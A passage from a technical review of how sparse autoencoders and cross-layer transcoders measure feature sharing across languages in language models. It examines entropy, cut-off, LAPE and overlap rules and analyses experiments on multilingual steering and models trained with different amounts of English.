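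Sequence length also affects the count, because a sequence counts once no matter how many of its tokens activate the latent. Suppose a latent fires on 20% of English tokens and 2% of Yoruba tokens, with each token independent of the others. It then fires at least once in 97% of 16-token English sequences and 28% of Yoruba ones, which reduces the English-to-Yoruba ratio from 10 to about 3.5. Lindsey and colleagues counted over whole paragraphs, which would reduce the ratio further.

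Entropy is also unreliable for latents that rarely fire. A latent that fires five times, once in each of five languages, scores just under 0.70, and one that fires once scores 0, even if the underlying feature occurs in all ten languages. In a separate analysis on 10,000 tokens, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* marks the language profiles of some latents as unreliable for this reason.

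The same study computes a second score from the 100 sequences that activate each latent most strongly, and this score is consistently lower than the first. The researchers link the gap in the earliest layers to latents that respond mainly to a single token. The gap may also arise because English activated the groups of latents they examined more strongly than other languages did. If a latent fires equally often in all five languages but most strongly in English, its top 100 sequences could be mostly English.

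To summarise a layer, they weight each latent's entropy by how often the latent fires. In the invented model, a shared feature fires ten times as often on balanced text as a language-specific one, so the true weighted score is 600/640, or 94%. The English-heavy dictionary gives 99%. Splitting the English latents leaves this at 99% if the finer latents divide the same firings among themselves. A weighted score is much less sensitive to gaps and splits than a count, but it measures how much of the firing comes from shared latents, not how many latents are shared.

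### A cut-off on one language's share

Under a simpler rule that uses the same fraction *s*, a latent is specific to a language if that language accounts for at least a fixed share of its firing. Shaikh and colleagues set the cut-off at 60% for Tiny Aya, and the transcoder study sets it at 50%.

Unequal amounts of text and unequal density bias this rule in the same way as they bias the entropy. If one language activates a latent *d* times as often as each of the other *n* − 1 languages, its share of the activations is *d*/(*d* + *n* − 1). The latent therefore counts as "specific" once *d* reaches 4 with five languages and a 50% cut-off, or 13.5 with ten languages and a 60% cut-off.

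Shaikh and colleagues met this problem with Irish, whose very high activation density made it look like the owner of most language-specific latents. They then gave each language an equal firing budget. One way to write such a correction is

$$b_\ell(f) = \frac{N_\ell(f)}{\sum_g N_\ell(g)}$$

where the sum runs over all latents *g*. The denominator is now all the firing in language $\ell$, which is the amount of text multiplied by the activation density, so both biases cancel when *b* replaces *N* in the formula for *s*. The correction has a cost. If a model really does use more features per token in Irish, the correction removes that difference as well.

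A latent that fails the cut-off for the language-specific class is not necessarily shared. Shaikh and colleagues have two classes between specific and universal. One contains latents with at least 50% of their firing in a single writing system. The other, called mixed, contains the latents that remain after those with an entropy across scripts of at least 0.70 are classed as universal. A merged latent with half its firing on Japanese and half on Bulgarian would fall outside the language-specific class, although neither of its features is shared.

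The transcoder study also requires a latent to fire on at least 3% of all tokens to count as language-specific. On text balanced across five languages, a latent that fires only in Arabic must therefore fire on 15% of Arabic tokens. If the counting text were 90% English, with 2.5% for each of the other four languages, no Arabic-only latent could qualify, even one that fired on every Arabic token. If a study applied such a minimum to shared latents as well, they would need to fire on only 3% of each language's tokens, and the shared fraction would rise.

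### Language activation probability entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed a rule that corrects for unequal text. They called it language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, and designed it for a model's own neurons. It starts from the firing rate in each language:

$$r_\ell(f) = \frac{\text{tokens of language } \ell \text{ on which } f \text{ fires}}{\text{all tokens of language } \ell}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}(f) = -\sum_\ell r'_\ell(f)\,\log r'_\ell(f)$$

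where $r'_\ell$ is the rate in one language divided by the sum of the rates in all of them. Doubling the amount of English text doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the English rate, so the score doesn't change. But LAPE does not correct for activation density. If every latent fires twice as often per token in Irish, every Irish rate doubles.

Dividing by tokens also introduces a smaller bias, because languages need different numbers of tokens to express the same content. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 professionally translated sentences that averaged about 26 tokens in English and 45 in Serbian written in Cyrillic. A latent that fires once per sentence in both languages therefore has a per-token rate 42% lower in Serbian than in English.

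Tang and colleagues sampled 100 million tokens per language and labelled the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific, which fixes the number of such neurons in advance. The largest Llama 2 model has 2.29 million neurons, so the rule labels about 23,000 of them, whatever the true number is. The rule is suitable for finding candidates to switch off in an experiment, but it can't be used to estimate the fraction shared across languages.

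They also required a neuron's firing rate in at least one language to reach the 95th percentile of all the rates. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the lowest 5%, explains that without such a minimum, neurons inactive in every language would trivially get a low entropy. The same applies to nearly dead latents. In a dictionary, however, this threshold hardly excludes anything. Andrylie and colleagues found that the 95th percentile was a rate of 0.0007 in their dictionaries, compared with about 0.5 for the neurons of the largest Llama 2 model.

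Two stricter conditions replaced the earlier criterion. In at least one language, a latent must fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples. It is then assigned to every language in which its rate is at least half its highest rate. If only one language qualifies, the latent is language-specific. Only about 1,000 of some 2 million latents meet these conditions, so the result describes very frequent latents rather than a sample of the whole dictionary.

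The 10% condition could reverse the effect of splitting in the invented model. If the 38 English latents fired often enough to qualify but the 300 finer ones did not, the count would include no English-specific latents. If all the other latents qualified and the other numbers stayed the same, the shared fraction would be 580 of 616, or 94%, instead of 63%. Andrylie and colleagues similarly suggest that English-specific latents may not always fire often enough to pass.

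All these entropies also depend on which languages are compared, as *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) points out for LAPE. A latent for Romance verb endings looks language-specific if Spanish is the only Romance language in the set, and widely shared if half the set is Romance. That paper's alternative ranks neurons separately for each language by how often they exceed a high percentile of the activations. LAPE is still used for both neurons and latents, for instance in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

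### Pairwise overlap

The rules so far classify latents one by one. Pairwise overlap compares two whole sets. If *A* is the set of latents active on text in one language and *B* the set active in another, the two common versions are

$$O(A \to B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

One-sided overlap divides the number of latents active in both languages by the number active in one of them, so each pair of languages has two values. The Jaccard index, which Lindsey and colleagues used, divides the same count by the number of latents active in either language. When both languages have the same number of active latents, a Jaccard index of 0.39 corresponds to a one-sided overlap of 0.56.

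For English and Yoruba in the invented model, the rules give the following results.

| What is counted | Shared fraction | English latents also active in Yoruba | Yoruba latents also active in English | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own features | 60% | 94% | 94% | 88% |
| English-heavy dictionary | 89% | 94% | 99% | 93% |
| The same, with English latents split | 63% | 66% | 99% | 66% |

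The split that seemed to correct the shared fraction makes the Jaccard index worse. The percentage of Yoruba's latents that are shared stays at 99% in both dictionaries because almost no latents are specific to Yoruba.

More text lets more latents fire at least once, so unequal samples produce sets of unequal size. Unequal activation density has the same effect. If 300 latents are active in one language and 100 in another, the Jaccard index can't exceed one third, even if all 100 are also active in the first. Large samples can instead bring almost every latent that ever fires into both sets, which pushes the index towards 1. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an extreme case outside multilingual research. Only 50 of a dictionary's 4,096 latents ever fired, and the average Jaccard index between nine tasks was 0.906. The paper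 warns that saturated sets and unequal samples may have inflated this average, and recommends comparison with random sets of matched size.

Karne deals with much of this by comparing single sentences. For each sentence, Karne used Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries to record which latents were active in Gemma 3 27B at the last token. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had a mean Jaccard index of 0.39 across layers, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences of similar length. Two English wordings of the same sentence reached only 0.63, which is a more realistic ceiling than 1. The English–Russian overlap is about halfway between the unrelated-sentence baseline and this ceiling.

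The transcoder study measures one-sided overlap between the sets of latents it classes as specific to each language. As printed, its rule puts a latent in a language's set only if that language accounts for at least half of the latent's firing. A latent can therefore belong to two sets only if each language accounts for exactly half, so the rule can't produce the overlaps of 77% to 89% that the paper reports. The researchers presumably used a different rule, and the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing it.

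### Shared latents that do not fire

Missing latents tend to inflate measured sharing, but a dictionary can also make it too low if latents learned mostly from English stay below their thresholds on Yoruba. Suppose a quarter of the 580 shared latents, or 145, are inactive on Yoruba text. English still has 618 active latents, but only 435 of them are also active in Yoruba, so the Jaccard index falls from 93% to 70%, well below the true value of 88%. If the same 145 latents were inactive in all nine smaller languages, they would count as English-specific, and the shared fraction would drop from 89% to 67%.

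Karne provides the closest evidence that latents fail in this way. Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatic labels described content, such as "Olympic athletes", then checked whether they also fired on other versions of the sentence. At four layers, they missed 7–15% of English paraphrases and 21–30% of Serbian versions. The gap between English and Serbian is an upper bound, since the selection favoured latents that work in English and Russian.

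Serbian has two scripts with a fixed correspondence between letters, so Karne could change the script and nothing else. At the deepest of the four layers, latents missed 26% of sentences in Latin script and 35% in Cyrillic. Differences in meaning or translation quality can't explain this difference. Karne connects it to the small amount of Serbian, especially Cyrillic Serbian, in the web text that models train on. The dictionary's training text could produce the same pattern if it had similar proportions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

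A weak activation can still exceed a latent's threshold. At one middle layer, the median active latent fired at 1.67 times its threshold, so its activation would have to fall by 40% before it became inactive. About 12% of active latents were within 10% of the threshold. Sin and colleagues measured gaps of 20% to 26% between groups of languages in a smaller Gemma model. Gaps of that size would deactivate some latents but not the typical one.

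How much gaps in a dictionary change the count depends on the rule for calling a feature shared. A latent that misses 30% of Serbian sentences lowers the overlap between individual sentences, but it still counts as active in Serbian if the rule only requires it to fire somewhere in a large corpus. Entropy also changes little, because a latent that fires half as often in nine languages as in English still scores 0.99 out of 1. Under the rule used by Andrylie and colleagues, the same latent switches from shared by ten languages to specific to English once its rate in the other nine falls just below half its English rate.

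### Why a rare language can look more universal

Absorption affects the languages that the dictionary covers well. In the version of the invented dictionary with 300 finer English latents, if 100 of them each took over the English cases of a different general latent, those 100 general latents would stop firing on English. They would still fire in the other nine languages, where nothing has replaced them. English would then have 780 active latents, of which 480 (62%) also fire in other languages. Yoruba would have 584, of which 580 (99%) also fire in other languages. In the model itself, the figure is 94% for both.

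Yoruba thus seems to rely almost entirely on universal features, while English seems to have many features of its own. The model treats the two languages in the same way, and the apparent difference comes from which latents the dictionary had room for. Two rare languages also look nearly identical, with a Jaccard index of 99%, compared with 54% for English and Yoruba.

The shared fraction stays at 63%, because a latent that fires in nine of the ten languages still counts as shared. The fraction falls only if absorption spreads to more languages. A general latent has an entropy of 0.70 if it is absorbed in five of the ten languages, and 0.30 if it is absorbed in eight. If it fires only in Yoruba, it counts as a Yoruba latent, even though all ten languages share the feature.

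Karne's results may include cases of this kind. Karne notes that when a latent fails to fire on a Serbian sentence, a more general one may fire in its place. Karne did not check which latents fired instead, so it is unclear how many of the misses this explains.

### Predicted errors

The table below shows which way each fault should move the apparent amount of sharing. These directions follow from the definitions and the invented model, not from observed errors. The table assumes that the counting text is balanced, that the count leaves out dead latents, and that absorption and splitting mainly affect well-covered languages while the other faults mainly affect rare ones. "Up" means the rule overstates sharing.

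| Fault | Entropy of firing counts | Cut-off on one language's share | LAPE as adapted by Andrylie and colleagues | Pairwise overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead: a rare language's latents do not fire on the counting text | Up; down if they fire only a few times | Up; down if they fire only a few times | Little change, since the 10% condition excludes such latents | Up |
| Missing: a rare language's own features have no latents | Up | Up | Up, but only for very frequent features | Up |
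| Absorbed: general latents stop firing in well-covered languages | Down as more languages are affected | No change until one language supplies most of the firing, then down | No change until one language is left, then down | Down for pairs with a well-covered language |
| Merged: one latent carries features of several languages | Up, slightly for two languages and more for many | Up if no language reaches the cut-off | Up if the firing rates are within a factor of two | Up |
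| Threshold too high: shared latents fire too rarely in rare languages | Slightly down | Down only if one language keeps most of the firing | Down if all other languages fall below half the highest rate | Down for single sentences, little change for large corpora |
| Split: one English feature has many finer latents | Down | Down | Down, or up if the finer latents miss the 10% condition | Down for pairs with English |

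## Controlled experiment: English-only against 21-language dictionaries for the same model

Published dictionaries differ in width, activation rule and amount of training as well as in language mix, so comparing them is a poor test of these predictions. Yusser Al Ghussin and colleagues come closest to a controlled test in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, where they trained the English-only and 21-language suites for the same models. They measured how well each suite could steer the model to answer in a chosen language, but didn't use the suites to count shared features.

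### Two suites with the same settings

Al Ghussin and colleagues trained JumpReLU dictionaries at several layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Eleven of the 21 languages, including English, are Germanic or Romance. The other ten include Russian, Hindi, Japanese, Maltese and Tibetan.

The training runs were small. Each covered about 123 million tokens, or 6% of its corpus, and took about three hours on one GPU.

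Both suites used the same width, learning rate, number of steps and sparsity penalty weight, so comparing them isolates the effect of the training text fairly well. However, the same penalty can produce a different L0 on different text, so the suites may also differ in sparsity. The English-only suite probably also saw a little text in other languages, since English Wikipedia contains many foreign names, titles and quotations, some in their original script.

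### What steering measures

To steer towards Danish, for example, Al Ghussin and colleagues run the dictionary on Danish sentences and average each latent's activation over all the tokens. They do the same for the other languages and subtract, which gives a list *w* with one entry per latent:

$$w = \bar z^{+} - \bar z^{-}$$

While the model is generating text, they encode each activation vector *x*, add *w* multiplied by a strength α, and decode the result. Finally, they add back the reconstruction error, the part of *x* that the dictionary failed to reproduce:

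$$x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}(z + \alpha w) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} + (x - \hat x) = x + \alpha\, W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, w$$

The encoded vector *z* cancels out. The whole procedure amounts to adding the same vector to every activation, whatever the text. Because the decoder is linear apart from its offset, that vector is also easy to interpret:

$$W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, w = \overline{\hat x}^{\,+} - \overline{\hat x}^{\,-}$$

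It is the mean reconstruction of activations on Danish text minus the mean reconstruction of activations on text in the other languages. If the dictionary reconstructed activations perfectly, this would equal the difference between the mean activations. Computing that difference directly, without a dictionary, is a simpler method called DiffMean.

So a dictionary can affect the outcome only through one average per language, and how it divides that average among latents doesn't matter. Suppose one dictionary has a general plural latent and another has absorbed it into separate English, German and Danish latents. If both reconstruct the activations equally well, they give the same steering vector, even though their counts of shared latents would be very different.

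Adding the error back also hides missing features. If the dictionary has no latents for Danish verb endings, the information about them stays in the error term and reaches the later layers unchanged. Missing latents could still weaken the steering vector, but an English-only dictionary is most likely to miss rare features, which hardly affect an average. A latent that fires at strength 1 on 0.2% of Danish tokens contributes only 0.002 to its entry in *w*.

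### Results in translation

The main test used about 1,000 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of professionally translated text. The model received an English sentence with an instruction in one language, such as the German for "Translate this sentence", while the steering vector pushed it towards another. The published scores are averages over all 380 such pairs of the 20 non-English languages.

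LangID is the percentage of outputs that an automatic classifier assigns to the intended language. SpBLEU measures the overlap in word pieces between an output and a reference translation, and COMET uses a neural network to estimate how well the output preserves the meaning. Each cell below gives the three scores in that order. "Scope" refers to the public dictionaries, which are Gemma Scope for Gemma and Llama Scope for Llama.

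| Model and layer | 21 languages | English only | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 0.0 / 1.1 / 4.1 | 0.0 / 1.1 / 4.1 | 74.4 / 8.0 / 49.6 |
| Gemma, 14 | 54.4 / 24.8 / 73.6 | 52.2 / 24.9 / 73.2 | 45.0 / 15.7 / 61.8 |
| Gemma, 23 | 24.3 / 19.7 / 58.2 | 21.7 / 18.9 / 55.3 | 25.3 / 12.5 / 44.2 |
| Gemma, 32 | 17.1 / 15.9 / 47.4 | 13.2 / 15.8 / 46.7 | 30.4 / 16.1 / 52.0 |
| Gemma, 40 | 0.0 / 2.7 / 9.3 | 0.0 / 2.5 / 8.3 | 0.1 / 4.7 / 13.3 |
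| Llama, 6 | 54.2 / 4.4 / 39.8 | 68.8 / 3.4 / 36.6 | 2.4 / 0.0 / 6.3 |
| Llama, 13 | 58.2 / 16.1 / 66.3 | 62.1 / 12.2 / 60.4 | 0.5 / 0.0 / 9.7 |
| Llama, 15 | 57.0 / 22.5 / 73.3 | 60.9 / 21.0 / 71.6 | 0.1 / 0.0 / 2.7 |
| Llama, 19 | 24.1 / 23.4 / 68.7 | 21.3 / 22.4 / 62.8 | 0.1 / 0.0 / 1.9 |
| Llama, 25 | 0.1 / 3.8 / 11.3 | 0.6 / 12.1 / 31.9 | 0.1 / 0.0 / 2.1 |

Al Ghussin and colleagues conclude that multilingual dictionaries "consistently outperform" English-only ones on both language identification (LangID) and quality. Their results don't support this for Llama, where the English-only suite has higher LangID at four of the five layers. The multilingual suite has better SpBLEU and COMET at four of the five, with the largest gains at layer 13. For Gemma, the multilingual suite is slightly ahead on most scores. At layer 14, the best layer, it leads by 2.2 points on LangID and 0.4 on COMET,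 and trails by 0.1 on SpBLEU.

SpBLEU and COMET probably cover only the outputs that the classifier labels as being in the intended language. At layer 25 of Llama, the English-only suite has a SpBLEU of 12.1, although only 0.6% of its outputs are in the intended language. Text in the wrong language shares few word pieces with the reference, so an average over all outputs could hardly reach 12.

If so, it makes sense to multiply the two scores, as *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) does in its study of steering. LangID times SpBLEU is highest at layer 14 of Gemma, where it is 13.5 for the multilingual suite and 13.0 for the English-only one, and at layer 15 of Llama, where it is 12.8 for both. The dictionary's language mix therefore makes almost no difference at each model's best layer. The multilingual suite's largest lead is at layer 13 of Llama, 9.4 against 7.6.

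With about 1,000 sentences for each of 380 pairs, chance variation between sentences should be small. But gaps of this size could still partly reflect variation between training runs, because two dictionaries trained on the same text from different random seeds also differ from each other, and Al Ghussin and colleagues give only one set of results per suite.

Steering strength may also matter. The experiment used an α of 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma, chosen after preliminary experiments and not tuned for each suite, layer or language. If the English-only suite produces longer steering vectors, its steering is stronger at the same α. *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance* (Zwirner, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied the strength for Llama 3.1 8B. Raising it by half substantially increased the share of outputs in the intended language, and halving it sharply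 reduced both that share and translation quality. A LangID gap of 4 points could therefore come from vector length alone.

Al Ghussin and colleagues also report a baseline without steering, in which Gemma scores 75.5 on LangID, 31.3 on SpBLEU and 85.1 on COMET, and Llama scores 91.1, 31.2 and 83.6. The researchers point out that these scores can't be compared directly with the steered ones, because the baseline is measured against the language of the prompt and the steered scores against the language of the steering vector. Llama's drop in LangID from 91 to about 60 therefore does not mean that steering made it worse at following instructions. The baseline mostly indicates how well each model translates without steering.

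### Results in summarisation

The second task was to summarise English articles, again with the prompt in one language and steering towards another. It was much smaller, with 108 articles and five languages (Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish). Each cell lists, in order, LangID, ROUGE-L (word overlap with a reference summary) and LaSE (similarity of meaning across languages). At the deepest layer tested in each model, no suite produced any output in the intended language.

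| Model and layer | 21 languages | English only | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 6 | 0.0 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 98.9 / 4.1 / 13.1 |
| Gemma, 14 | 48.3 / 4.2 / 16.6 | 42.9 / 4.0 / 15.8 | 57.7 / 3.8 / 18.5 |
| Gemma, 23 | 11.8 / 1.3 / 12.4 | 10.8 / 1.2 / 11.3 | 21.4 / 1.8 / 11.5 |
| Gemma, 32 | 9.4 / 1.3 / 11.4 | 5.5 / 1.1 / 10.0 | 17.0 / 1.5 / 15.8 |
| Llama, 6 | 78.7 / 3.3 / 15.8 | 79.9 / 2.9 / 16.2 | 0.0 / 0.2 / 0.0 |
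| Llama, 13 | 66.3 / 3.9 / 24.9 | 59.3 / 3.7 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Llama, 15 | 30.5 / 2.1 / 30.5 | 44.5 / 4.6 / 27.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Llama, 19 | 3.8 / 1.8 / 17.6 | 6.8 / 2.5 / 9.9 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

For Gemma, the multilingual suite is again a little ahead. For Llama, the order changes from layer to layer. The multilingual suite leads on LangID and trails on LaSE at layer 13, and the reverse is true at layer 15. The same caveat applies to the unsteered baselines, which are 36.5, 3.5 and 22.9 for Gemma and 16.9, 2.9 and 32.9 for Llama.

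Gemma Scope, which was trained mainly on English, often does better than both new suites, with the highest LangID at all four Gemma layers in the table and the highest LaSE at three. It differs from the new suites in more than its training text, so these results aren't evidence that training on English is better. But they make it hard to argue that a dictionary needs balanced text to steer between languages.

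At layer 6 of Gemma, both new suites fail completely, while Gemma Scope reaches 74% in translation and 99% in summarisation. Since both suites fail, the language mix was not the cause. Their translation scores are identical to two decimal places, as would be expected if neither steering vector had any effect and both runs returned the unsteered output.

### Do multilingual features collapse?

When used for steering, the English-only suite put over 60% of Llama's translations into the intended language at layers 13 and 15, slightly more than the multilingual suite did. It should have been nearly useless for this if the features of other languages generally collapsed in an English-only dictionary, as the paper suggests they may. English-only dictionaries must preserve at least the average difference between one language and the others.

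English-only dictionaries could still do much worse in a few languages without changing the averages much. Over half of the 20 steering languages are European, and ten are Germanic or Romance languages, to which latents learned from English may transfer well. If multilingual training raised LangID by 20 points for Maltese and Tibetan and changed nothing else, the average over 20 languages would rise by only 2 points, about the gap at layer 14 of Gemma. Al Ghussin and colleagues publish results for individual languages as heat maps of the difference from the Scope suites, and their numerical tables contain only averages.

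A better dictionary is unlikely to improve steering into Tibetan much, though. *CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) tested several steering methods on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, using a score that combines language control with relevance. DiffMean, which steers with the model's own mean activations instead of a dictionary, scored 95.4 for German and 90.1 for Danish but only 8.5 for Tibetan.

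The experiment also can't settle whether rarer features collapse, because they contribute so little to an average. An English-only dictionary could lack every latent for Danish grammar and still be used to steer the model into Danish if it captured one direction that distinguishes Danish from other languages. The claim about low-frequency features may well be right, given what the training loss rewards, but these scores provide almost no evidence for it.

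### Multilinguality and separability

Al Ghussin and colleagues also computed two scores that look closer to a measure of sharing. At each layer, they take the contrast vector for every language (its mean minus the mean of the others) and correlate each pair of vectors. From the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix, they calculate

$$f = \frac{\max_j \lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}, \qquad s = 1 - f$$

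They call *f* multilinguality and *s* separability. A high *f* means that most of the variation among the language vectors lies along a single axis. Their rule is to steer where both scores equal 0.5, which they interpret as a balance between shared structure and differences between languages. In the models' raw activations, the scores meet around layer 15 in Llama and at layers 14 and 23 in Gemma.

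The rule may be useful for choosing layers, but *f* does not measure how many features are shared. A latent with the same mean activation in every language cancels out of every contrast vector, so the most widely shared features have no effect on the score. Each vector is also defined relative to the other languages, so the vectors sum to zero when suitably weighted. They therefore can't all point the same way, and a high *f* must come from languages on opposite sides of one axis.

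Two invented dictionaries illustrate this for 21 languages with equal amounts of text. The only language difference the first can detect is between English and everything else, so the English vector points one way and the other 20 point the opposite way. Every correlation is therefore 1 or −1, multilinguality is 1 and separability is 0. The second has one equally strong latent for each language, so every correlation is −0.05 and multilinguality is only 0.05. Adding a thousand universal latents to either dictionary would not change these values. The first dictionary has the maximum "multilinguality" because it lacks separate latents for the other 20 languages.

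Al Ghussin and colleagues found that Llama Scope had low separability at every layer, well below that of the raw activations, and that the two scores were never equal. They attribute this to both English-skewed training text and the design of the dictionaries. The pattern resembles that of the first invented dictionary. But correlations depend heavily on the largest entries, so a few latents with very high activations could produce the same result in a dictionary with many latents for other languages.

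### Why Llama Scope fails at steering

Steering with Llama Scope produced the intended language in at most 2.4% of translations. English training text can't fully explain this, because the new English-only suite did far better with the same model, steering procedure and number of latents per dimension.

Llama Scope also has latents for other languages, at least for widely used ones. Zwirner and colleagues steered the model by adding the decoder direction of a single Llama Scope latent. The share of translations in the intended language was 97% for German, 98% for Spanish, 99% for French, 85% for Japanese and 74% for Chinese. They tried several latents at every layer and reported the best, with 100 translations per language, so the figures are probably a little optimistic. Even so, this steering could not work if the dictionaries' multilingual features had collapsed.

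Wong and colleagues found such latents by recording which ones fired in every one of 100 sentences in a language, then discarding those that also fired in every one of 100 sequences of random tokens. Fewer than five latents per language usually remained. When they removed the directions of the top two at each layer, the model became worse at predicting text in that language but hardly changed on others. But English had few specific latents, and removing them had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts. Their filter could also be partly responsible, because random tokens from the model's vocabulary are likely to include many English word pieces.

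They then compared steering methods on twelve languages and scored each by the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by BLEU, another overlap score. "All latents" in the table is the method Al Ghussin and colleagues used, a difference of means over the whole dictionary.

| Model | Dictionaries | A few selected latents | All latents | DiffMean, no dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | Gemma Scope 2 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
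| Gemma 3 4B | Gemma Scope 2 | 26.6 | 23.2 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope | 23.4 | 4.7 | 22.2 |

Using all latents works almost as well as DiffMean for the Gemma models, as expected of dictionaries that reconstruct the average difference between languages well. It fails for Llama Scope, although a few latents from the same dictionary work better than DiffMean. The Llama Scope dictionary therefore contains useful directions, but something else in the average outweighs them.

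A badly chosen steering strength is not enough to explain the failure. α = 5 may have been wrong for Llama Scope in the original experiment, but the method still failed when Wong and colleagues scaled all steering vectors to the same length and tuned the strength.

The scale of the activations is a more likely explanation. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) scaled the activations to a fixed length for training, then rescaled the finished weights to work on raw activations. If other researchers' software applied the scaling twice or not at all, the wrong latents would fire, distorting the averages. The decoder direction of a single latent would still be correct, which would explain why single latents work. Nobody seems to have checked whether this happened in either study.

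Alternatively, the software may have worked correctly and the general latents may have caused the problem. Wong and colleagues found that latents not specific to any language fire on all five languages they examined, but notably more strongly on English. Those differences don't cancel in a difference of means, so with many such latents, the steering vector could mostly represent how English-like the text is. The stronger response to English may come from the model's training text rather than the dictionary's.

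### Measurements still missing

Al Ghussin and colleagues do not report dead latents, explained variance or shared fractions for each language, so their results can't be used to estimate how much the language mix changes a count. But they released both suites under an open licence, and the missing measurements would take little work. One could run both suites on the same FLORES sentences in all 21 languages, measure how well each suite reconstructs each language, and apply the same counting rules to both.

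The theory makes fairly definite predictions for such a test. Explained variance should fall further in Maltese and Korean than in Dutch when the dictionary is trained only on English. The multilingual suite should have more latents specific to languages other than English and fewer specific to English. The shared fraction is harder to predict, because dictionaries of this size might spend most of their latents on shared features under either mix. Each dictionary takes only three GPU-hours to train, so training several copies of each to measure how much of any gap is due to chance would also be feasible.

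No one appears to have published a measurement of this kind on the released dictionaries, and no other study from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary only the mix of languages in the dictionary's training data.

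## Controlled experiment: changing the model's language mix while the dictionary stays balanced

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, the source of the entropy and overlap rules described earlier, Harrasse and colleagues trained small models on different proportions of English. They gave each model a dictionary trained on balanced text. If two of these models differ in how much they seem to share across languages, the dictionary's language mix can't be the direct cause. The paper appeared in November 2025 and was revised in February 2026. Jin (2026), a co-author, lists it under MeLLM at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference.

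### Models and transcoders

The main models follow the design of GPT-2, with 12 layers, 768 dimensions and 177 million parameters. Harrasse and colleagues trained each on about 3.55 billion tokens in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, depending on the model. They trained a further model on equal parts of the other four languages, with no English. They also trained smaller models on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, and examined the existing model Llama 3.2 1B for comparison.

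The table shows how much text the four models with English saw, assuming that the other languages split the remainder equally.

| English share | English tokens | Tokens in each other language |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 710 million | 710 million |
| 50% | 1.8 billion | 440 million |
| 70% | 2.5 billion | 270 million |
| 90% | 3.2 billion | 89 million |

The researchers trained one tokenizer on equal amounts of each language and used it for all the models, so an Arabic word breaks into the same pieces in every model.

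Harrasse and colleagues trained a separate cross-layer transcoder for each GPT-2-style model, with JumpReLU activations and 24,576 latents per layer. They trained each transcoder on about 200 million tokens, in 16-token snippets, and sampled the five languages equally, which they say is necessary for a fair comparison. With about 40 million tokens per language, the transcoder for the 90% English model was trained on nearly half as much Arabic as the model itself.

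By the rule of thumb from Anthropic's dictionaries, a layer with 24,576 living latents should have a latent for any feature that appears on at least one in 4,900 tokens of a single language. This threshold is the same for all five languages, and common grammatical features should be well above it even if many latents are dead.

But equal amounts of text only equalise how often features appear, not how strong they are. If an Arabic feature is half as strong as an equally common English one, learning it reduces the transcoder's squared error by only about a quarter as much. Harrasse and colleagues found that English prompts activated task-relevant latents more strongly than prompts in other languages did. The gap narrowed as the models' training text became more balanced, but it didn't close. A transcoder trained on balanced text could therefore still favour English in a model trained mostly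 on English, and miss Arabic features that the model represents weakly.

The design also omits half of the possible combinations, because none of these models has an English-heavy transcoder to compare with the balanced one. The models are public, and 200 million tokens is a small training run by the field's standards. Training a second transcoder on mostly English text for the 20% English model would directly measure how much the dictionary's language mix changes the count of shared features.

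### How sharing changes across layers

Harrasse and colleagues found that the firing-weighted entropy is low in the first layers, rises in the middle and falls towards the end under every mix from 20% to 90% English. The model trained without English has the same curve as the one trained with 20%, peaking in layers 5 and 6. The researchers conclude that a shared multilingual space does not depend on English being dominant.

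Lindsey and colleagues found the most overlap between languages in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using transcoders whose language mix Anthropic has not disclosed. An English-heavy dictionary could have inflated that overlap, but the same peak appears in this experiment with balanced dictionaries, so it does not require English-heavy dictionary training data.

The height of the peak is less informative. Even on balanced text, a transcoder with too few latents will favour shared features because they are more frequent. This bias should affect all layers to some extent and wouldn't create a peak by itself. However, the number of dead latents and the explained variance vary between layers in these transcoders, so the bias may vary too.

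The low scores in the first layers depend partly on the choice of measure. The published curves score each latent on its top 100 sequences, but the earliest layers score noticeably higher on a large sample of text. Some latents in these layers fire weakly on unrelated tokens in other languages, and the top 100 sequences mostly exclude these weak activations. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, which applies sparse autoencoders to Gemma 2 2B in the same five languages, reports that shared features dominate the early layers. The two studies use different models and kinds of dictionary, so both results could be right, but the claim that sharing starts low seems much less secure than the claim that it is high in the middle layers.

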